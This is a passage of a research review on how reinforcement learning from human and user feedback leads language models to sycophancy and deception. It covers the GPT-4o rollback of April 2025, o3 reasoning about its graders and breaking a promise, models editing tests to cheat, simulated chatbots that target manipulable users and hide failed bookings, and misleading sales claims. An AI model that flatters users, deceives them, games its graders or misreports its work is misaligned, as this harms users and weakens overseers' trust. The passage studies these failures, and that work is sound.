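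The last point is fair. Every reward model can be exploited to some degree, and if that were enough to make deception intended, no sophistry would count as unintended. The comparison with the debate study is weaker, because the judges in that study had help that the reward models lacked, such as verified quotations and, in some versions, an opponent who argued for the other answer.

The reply also calls the experiment a model organism, meaning a system that researchers deliberately build with a flaw so they can study it. That description is reasonable, but the 2024 paper describes its training as standard and innocuous, and contrasts it with earlier studies that used rewards designed to be hacked. Readers who took the experiment as an example of normal practice were relying on the paper's description.

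The measured rise in human error still holds, because the critique finds fault with the training that made the policy so convincing, not with the rating stage. Readers had the full passage and didn't know which model they were judging, yet they accepted many more wrong answers from the policy after it was trained. If anything, the faults make it clearer that a policy trained to score well with a reward model that couldn't check its claims also persuaded people who could have checked them but had only three minutes.

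The claim about standard RLHF doesn't hold as originally stated. A developer who wants correct answers about a document would normally let the policy read it, and the size of the effect in the reading task doesn't show how often RLHF produces misleading models when the policy has that access. The result applies more directly where the evaluator lacks the source, such as when raters judge a summary without reading the original. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in a deployed product through training on user feedback.

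The programming result is more reliable, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the experiment was openly designed to use a reward based on two easy tests. It shows what happens when the reward copies the habits of hurried raters, but developers who have thorough tests might not get the same result. When Wen and colleagues used the full set of tests as the reward, correctness improved.

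### Newer models that reason about their graders

Wen and colleagues' policy didn't need any representation of raters, but recent models can reason explicitly about how their outputs will be scored. Most of the evidence for this comes from training with automatic graders (programs or models that score outputs) rather than human ratings.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. The paper defines metagaming as reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. In one example, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that hidden tests would run after it submitted its code. Metagaming became more common during training, both on difficult engineering tasks and on tests of whether the model behaves as its developers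 intend. On those behavioural tests, the share of samples that explicitly mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also rose on a task where reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend.

Misbehaviour did not consistently increase as the model reasoned more about graders. Successful reward hacking in the training tasks remained very rare, and on a survey that tempts the model to lie about its answers, the rate of misbehaviour fluctuated but ended near where it began. Later training reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples on a task that tempts the model to falsify logs, where misbehaviour also fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large drop in metagaming means the model stopped reasoning this way or just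 stopped writing it down.

What a model writes is therefore an uncertain guide to what drives its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured the behaviour directly. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. By reward-seeking they mean that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants is a poor test, since a capable model may recognise the test and act accordingly. They changed its beliefs through further training instead:

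1. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. Half of the documents stated that the grader rewards one way of writing code, and half that users prefer the opposite way.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first way.

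If the first copy uses it far more often, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. The swap is needed because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may infer that users prefer the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues ran this test on four checkpoints (saved versions) from the o3 run, using harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training progressed, whether the alternative was to follow users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the choice was between two of those alternatives, the balance changed much less.

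In a test with more at stake, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish the task. One copy had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished. Late in training, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late model broke its promise at a rate near 87% even before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest. The difference came from the second copy's belief that the grader rewards honesty.

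The method also gave sensible results on two models known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both models, which learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the trained version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. The method was less successful with a model that the researchers had trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

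The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and the increase was unclear on two of the four main sets of programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% isn't an estimate for the o3 that people used. The study also didn't measure whether human raters made more mistakes. It is relevant to human feedback because a model that has learned to work out what a grader rewards might apply the same skill to a person, and could then find persuasive errors without trial and error, though no one has tested this.

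Actual cheating has not risen steadily. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, which detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. By December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) had covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would be an improvement for users, but it could mean either that the models care less about the grader or that they have learned that graders now penalise cheating. Good behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, because in the promise experiment the late checkpoint almost always kept its word when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

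## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and ratings from users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update's training reward came partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike paid raters, who usually judge replies to somebody else's question, these users were rating replies to their own questions, often about their plans, opinions and quarrels.

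OpenAI described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

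### The added reward

OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, so the policy learns to flatter even though the primary signal is as accurate as before.

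Thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

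It is also unclear how new the practice was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter statement from 29 April, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, whereas the later account calls the reward based on them an addition. OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way before, but neither statement explains this.

### Why the checks did not stop the launch

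The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for harm by malicious users, so a model that encourages an ordinary user's bad idea could pass them.

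OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing the new version with the old on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update. This is weak evidence of quality because users' approval was also a training signal, and Casper and colleagues had objected to using approval for both training and evaluation. The test could detect immediate dislike of a model, but it was unlikely to show whether people liked it for the wrong reasons.

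Expert testers who knew the Model Spec well spent time talking to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Despite these impressions, OpenAI launched the update because the numbers showed that users responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

### How a mild preference for agreement grows

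Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation turns a bias in ratings into a larger bias in the policy. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies that agree. From the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the trained policy's share is

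new share = p · m₁ ÷ (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. As before, r is the proxy reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Agreement increases if m₁ is larger than m₀ and decreases if it is smaller.

In the simplest case, all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies have another. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^10, about 58. A model that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training agrees 94% of the time afterwards. The table gives the trained policy's rate of agreement for other values, starting from the same 20%.

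| Comparisons won by the agreeing reply | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| 52% | 21% | 23% | 36% |
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

If agreeing replies score higher, making them more common raises the average reward, even once the policy agrees as often as raters prefer agreement. Only the KL penalty limits this increase. If raters slightly prefer corrections, the same process reduces sycophancy, as in the top row.

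Scores vary within each kind of reply, and this can change whether training increases or reduces agreement. Suppose raters choose one agreeing reply 60% of the time over nine of ten equally likely corrections, but only 1% of the time over the tenth, which is excellent. They prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet training reduces it because the excellent correction has a very high score. When optimisation is weak, training favours the kind of reply with the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues prove that the difference between the two averages equals the average log-odds of the raters' choices, provided that the reward model can reproduce those choices exactly.

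When optimisation is strong, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10% score 2. Corrections score higher on average, and at β = 1 agreement falls from 20% to 13%. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.25, agreement rises to 58% because the policy favours the few agreeing replies that score 2. A developer who tested for sycophancy only under weak optimisation would see an improvement and could miss the later increase.

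If the starting model almost always corrects a particular false belief, the probability of agreement, p, is close to zero and moderate optimisation changes it little. Best-of-n also increases agreement when agreeing replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested these predictions with public reward models. For each prompt containing a false belief, they had a language model write 64 replies agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then used best-of-n on replies from a different model. As n grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

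The second result follows partly from the method, since best-of-n picks whatever the reward model scores highly. It still shows that a bias measured on one model's replies can predict what happens to another model's replies. But the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so the 30% to 40% figure doesn't mean that optimising against them would increase sycophancy overall.

### Penalising agreement

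The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the 60% example λ is 0.41, exactly the amount by which agreeing replies outscored the others, and agreement returns to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. It therefore changes as little as possible of what the policy learned from the ratings.

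The penalty only prevents an increase, so the original 20% remains. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false and have a program that detects agreement, including agreement by omission or selective framing. Optimising against an imperfect detector can teach the policy to agree in ways the detector misses. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. This guarantees only that agreement doesn't rise on average.

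They did not train a model with the correction, but Papadatos and Freedman had tried something similar in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). Papadatos and Freedman used a probe to estimate sycophancy and subtracted the estimate from an existing reward model's score. They then measured how much more positive a model's feedback on a text was when the user claimed to like the text rather than dislike it. Stronger optimisation against the original reward widened this gap, while optimisation against the corrected reward narrowed it.

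### How far raters reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of whether raters have the bias towards agreement that the theory assumes. It used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from a public preference dataset for 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and measured how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies, a preference that conflicts with the bias towards agreement when the user is wrong.

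That may be why optimisation had mixed effects in the same study. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat the user's mistakes. But best-of-n sampling with the same preference model made an earlier model less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or to adopt a wrong answer the user suggested.

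Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts that each stated a misconception. The preference model chose a persuasive sycophantic reply over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions, so the test is weak evidence of how a mistaken user would vote.

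Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models are more sycophantic when trained on ratings from people who wrote the prompts themselves than on ratings from independent raters. If a rater shares a false belief expressed in the prompt, a reply that agrees with it seems correct to them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a clear case, because the person who holds the belief also judges the reply.

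Newer data give this some support. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three preference datasets, using an AI judge to score how far each reply validated the user. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which the winner was less validating from the share in which it was more so:

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
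|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the user's role | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and the two replies being compared were most often equally validating. Much of that preference also occurs where the user is right and agreement is appropriate. But when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena users favoured validation far more than the annotators in the other datasets did. The datasets also differ in their prompts, the models compared and the instructions to raters, so this difference cannot be attributed solely to users judging replies to their own questions.

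### Experiments on users' approval

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of agreement from these other differences. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the paper reports each model's difference from a human rate of 39% on general advice questions.

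On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero by construction because the sample included only posts with that verdict. In an example quoted by The Decoder, an AI news site, someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that this wasn't wrong, and called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

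Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma where online opinion was against them, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either affirmed them or did not.

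Participants rated the affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. Where the advice came from an AI, they also trusted the affirming version 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. But in the live conversations, affirmation raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 25% and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where that belief rose by 43% to 62% and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21% to 28%.

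A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to these judgments, so giving the model a more neutral tone probably wouldn't help. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its influence on them.

This is good evidence that a reward based on users' ratings can favour harmful replies, because the same replies earned higher ratings and made people less willing to apologise. It doesn't show that users prefer flattery to every kind of honest reply. The experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as affirming. A tactful reply that raised the other person's point of view might have earned better ratings than open disapproval. In the live conversations, nobody established who was at fault, so some of the affirmed participants may have been right.

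### Sycophancy from earlier training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models after each stage of training to find out how much sycophancy preference training adds. It measured how often the models gave up correct answers under pressure, sided with the user's opinions, and flattered users who asked for advice. Across the nine resulting comparisons, models that had been trained on example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

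OLMo 3 became 11.7 points more likely to side with the user's opinion during its final training stage, which used problems that a program can mark and no human preferences. This was one of the largest increases late in training.

These results are evidence against blaming human raters for sycophancy in general, but they are weaker evidence about GPT-4o. None of the three model families used a reward from thumbs ratings, and OpenAI saw a marked change between one version of the same model and the next. Yang and colleagues also note that much of the example data came from larger models that had undergone preference training. Some of the sycophancy may therefore have been learned from those models' outputs.

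### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its two statements, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. For training, it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings.

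There is evidence that OpenAI followed through on testing. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes a sycophancy test, scored so that lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast version produced sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October update that added tests for emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it has ever blocked a launch over sycophancy.

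OpenAI also changed the training by scoring GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, which resembles the penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues. The reported improvement is large, but it may overstate the real one if a similar grader supplied both the training signal and the test. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler flattery is an improvement in the short term but raises the concern that training against visible sycophancy will eventually teach models to hide it from users.

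An automatic grader can also introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges were instructed to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this problem, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

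OpenAI still used users' preferences in GPT-5. It continuously trained the router, the component that decides which model answers each message, on signals that included measured correctness and how often users preferred a response. The router doesn't write replies, so it has less scope for flattery than the April reward had, but it could still favour whichever model pleases users more.

By October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had tested whether personal information about the user makes models more sycophantic, giving 14 models the same 3,298 messages with and without a user profile. Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A long analytical text with no personal content slightly lowered it, so the length of the added text doesn't explain the increase. Adding conversations with a different person also raised it,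 which suggests that models become more agreeable in a personal setting even when the details don't match the user. In 2025, OpenAI had suspected that memory had a similar effect, and one of the remedies it announced was to offer users more personalisation.

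## Simulated users who can be manipulated, and ratings given later

The GPT-4o episode could not isolate the effect of training on users' approval, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied that effect in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels alone, with AI models playing the users.

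### Four settings and their simulated users

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations. In most settings, a second copy of the Llama model played the user and, in that role, rated each reply from 1 to 10.

In each round, the policy held thousands of conversations. The best-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The policy then trained on these labels with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a method that needs only good and bad examples, not two replies to the same prompt. The next round used the updated policy. There were four settings:

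- **Therapy talk.** The user describes a harmful habit or urge and wants support for it. The policy learned to encourage the behaviour and stopped mentioning its consequences.
- **Booking.** The user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see the error. This is the restricted view that Lang and colleagues analysed. The policy learned to report a successful booking, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.
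- **Advice on actions.** The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling. Users who go ahead have a good experience at first, which raises their later ratings. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** The user's question hints at a political opinion. The starting model already tended to agree, and the trained policy agreed strongly even with extreme views.

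Harmful replies became common within a few rounds, although KTO doesn't search for new tactics. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

### When only 2% of users can be manipulated

In those runs, every user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. Each conversation began with notes like those a chatbot's memory might hold, such as the user's age, job and history. The notes described manipulable users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and described the users who did not reward it as independent.

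Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them, about as often as when the group was much larger. It gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In one test, a chef wrote that he had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the policy praised him for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes of his anger. It blamed his staff and family and urged him to dominate them when the notes described him as gullible.

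A calculation with invented ratings shows why training favours this split:

| Policy | Rating from manipulable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only manipulable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would be a disaster for the ratings, but encouraging only the manipulable users earns the highest average of all.

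However, the policy has to recognise which users are manipulable. With these ratings, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the chance that a user is manipulable exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. If half of all users are manipulable, a weak clue is enough. If 2% are, the clue must be about 59 times as common among manipulable users as among the rest. A note calling the user gullible can be a strong enough clue, and the 2% experiment gave the policy such a note.

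Follow-up experiments used weaker or stranger clues about which users could be manipulated, but made half the users manipulable. When the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the policy learned to target the right group even faster. When there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, the policy had to judge from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with other users. These runs show that the clue can be arbitrary, but they don't show that a weak clue would be enough if only 2% of users were manipulable.

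In a post summarising the work, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of manipulable users matters more than their share. A language model, for instance, can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. A popular product would supply plenty of examples even if very few of its users were manipulable. But the share still matters when the clues to who is manipulable are weak, because the policy loses reward when it mistakes an ordinary user for a manipulable one.

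### Why averages and standard tests miss the harm

In the invented example, targeting raises the average rating by 0.1 points and affects one user in fifty. A developer watching the average would see a slight improvement. Reading conversations works better, because a random sample of 100 therapy conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one manipulable user. In a general-purpose product, where few conversations resemble therapy, the sample would have to be far larger.

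Williams and colleagues also ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a standard toxicity test. Higher scores are worse:

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users manipulable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% manipulable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

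The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse than the original on the test questions, which come without notes about the user and so lack the cue that sets off the harmful behaviour. Researchers call a behaviour that depends on a hidden cue a backdoor. An attacker usually plants a backdoor, but this one arose from ordinary optimisation.

Adding the cue to the test questions might expose the problem. One of the researchers commented on the post that they expected much worse scores if the questions described a manipulable user. The team also suggested in a comment that developers could feasibly run regular tests with each user's stored memory, but that these would probably catch only some of the harm.

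Reading the model's reasoning may not help much. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always presented harmful encouragement as good for the user. They had repeatedly instructed the model to justify its goals, which may have produced some of these rationalisations.

### Safety data and filtering

One remedy was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk. Yet the model scored much better on the standard tests than it had before training (last row of the table), so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked. The safety examples probably resemble the tests more than a conversation with a manipulable user, so the model could learn to behave well on the tests while still behaving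 badly with such users.

The other remedy used an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the policy trained on them. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a cut-off at 2. They also tried using rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting and none solved the problem.

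In therapy talk, the judge recognised harmful replies well. It eventually rejected almost every conversation, but the policy kept producing harmful replies. The replies that passed were mild, and among these the slightly more encouraging ones got higher ratings. Suppose replies have harm levels from 0 to 5, ratings rise with each level, and the filter removes everything above 2. Training then rewards level 2 and penalises level 0. The policy learns that more encouragement is better, and the remaining data contain no evidence that it should stop at 2. Using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples should provide that evidence, so it is surprising that this didn't work better.

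The same judge would be more useful for screening replies before users see them, at least in therapy talk and politics, where it could detect most of the harmful ones. It did much worse in the other two settings.

In the booking task, filtering changed how the policy deceived users. The judge's input showed that the tool had failed, and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deceptive. The judge removed conversations in which the policy falsely claimed success, and the policy stopped making such claims. Instead, it learned to discourage users from booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. The policy trained without a filter invented ticket details, while the one trained with a filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error.

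The filter removed tactics that the judge recognised, so the tactics that still earned high ratings were ones the judge missed. They are also harder for users to discover. A user who was falsely told that a booking went through will find out on the day, but one who has decided not to go may never learn that the tool failed.

### How much the simulation can show

No real users took part in these experiments, and some settings were artificial because the booking tool failed every time or risky choices reliably turned out well at first. Williams and colleagues accept this, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They add that the 2% result makes realism less important, because a small minority of real users who resemble the simulated ones would be enough for the behaviour to emerge. Repeating the experiment with vulnerable people would be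 expensive and ethically difficult.

That is a good answer to the objection that the result is irrelevant, but a developer can't judge from it how large the risk is. The simulated users scored every reply, whereas real users rate few of their conversations, and not very consistently. The policy was also trained on users' approval alone, while OpenAI combined thumbs ratings with other rewards.

The measurements may also slightly exaggerate the targeting. For milder topics such as overeating, the AI judge counted encouragement as harmful only if it could see that the user was gullible. The researchers estimate that without that information, measured harm could reach only about 85%.

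Paid raters are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its output, but it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. However, crowdworkers who chat with a model while rating it, as in the project by Bai and colleagues, do reveal something about themselves.

### High satisfaction and poor purchases

Some people give undeserved ratings that they would change once they saw the consequences, such as a traveller who arrives to find no booking. *RLHS* proposes collecting ratings at that later point. Its main test is a simulated shop where a chatbot knows the features of three products. The customer has one essential requirement and can see at most the prices. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer, decides what to buy and compares the service from two chatbots.

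The study measures true quality by what the customer buys. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on comparisons made straight after the conversation, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true quality fell to −0.71, which is worse than if the customers had bought nothing.

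Much the same group then examined what such chatbots had learned to tell customers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for truth. They varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted:

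| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, the chatbot's claim that the product has the feature is based on a known fact 73% of the time before training and 39% of the time afterwards. A customer who ignored the chatbot would put the chance that the product is known to have the feature at 33%.

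Liang and colleagues estimated the chatbot's beliefs about the products from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, then measured how closely its claims followed those beliefs. Their index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between belief and claim, so it is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training, which means the chatbot's claims had become less tied to its beliefs and it had not simply become confused about the products.

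Satisfaction rose at the same time, with more than 80% of responses receiving the top rating. The study also reports a 57.8% increase in paltering (using true statements to mislead) and a 55.6% increase in unverified claims. On two broader sets of prompts, misleading language increased by only about 4% to 10%. An AI judge identified the misleading language, and people given the same task agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. The results for claims about product features are stronger evidence because the right answers were known. The ratings used in training were simulated, so neither study shows how quickly real customers' ratings would have the same effect.

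### Rating the answer after the purchase

The proposed remedy, hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating. After the customer decides, a model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that a television lacks a feature. The evaluator then compares the two chatbots.

One of the examples in *RLHS* concerns a customer who needs a television that plays 3D films. Option B costs $1,475 and plays them. Option C costs $953, and its description doesn't mention 3D. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claims that C plays 3D films, so the customer buys C. The chatbot trained with hindsight explains that C's description doesn't specify this, and the customer buys B. To compare the ratings, suppose that a television is worth $1,700 to this customer with 3D and $500 without, and that C turns out not to have it:

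| Answer | Purchase | Expected benefit when buying | Actual benefit after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | C, $953 | $1,700 − $953 = $747 | $500 − $953 = −$453 |
| Honest | B, $1,475 | $1,700 − $1,475 = $225 | $1,700 − $1,475 = $225 |

The misleading answer looks $522 better than the honest one before delivery but turns out to be $678 worse afterwards. If every $500 of benefit adds one point to an answer's score, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the misleading answer wins 74% of immediate comparisons but only 20% of later ones. This reversal would occur even if the customer were somewhat sceptical, because the misleading answer wins most immediate comparisons as long as the customer thinks C is at least 57% likely to play 3D films.

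The chatbot can raise the immediate rating with a false claim, because that rating depends on what the customer believes. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, so the false claim no longer helps once the purchase disappoints. The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. With hindsight ratings, true quality in the shop rose to 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes, and to 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model did. But if the simulator consistently and wrongly predicted that buyers love a certain product, the policy would learn to recommend it.

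The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B, each on 100 people recruited online. Participants questioned the chatbot, chose whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, which gave a measure of regret.

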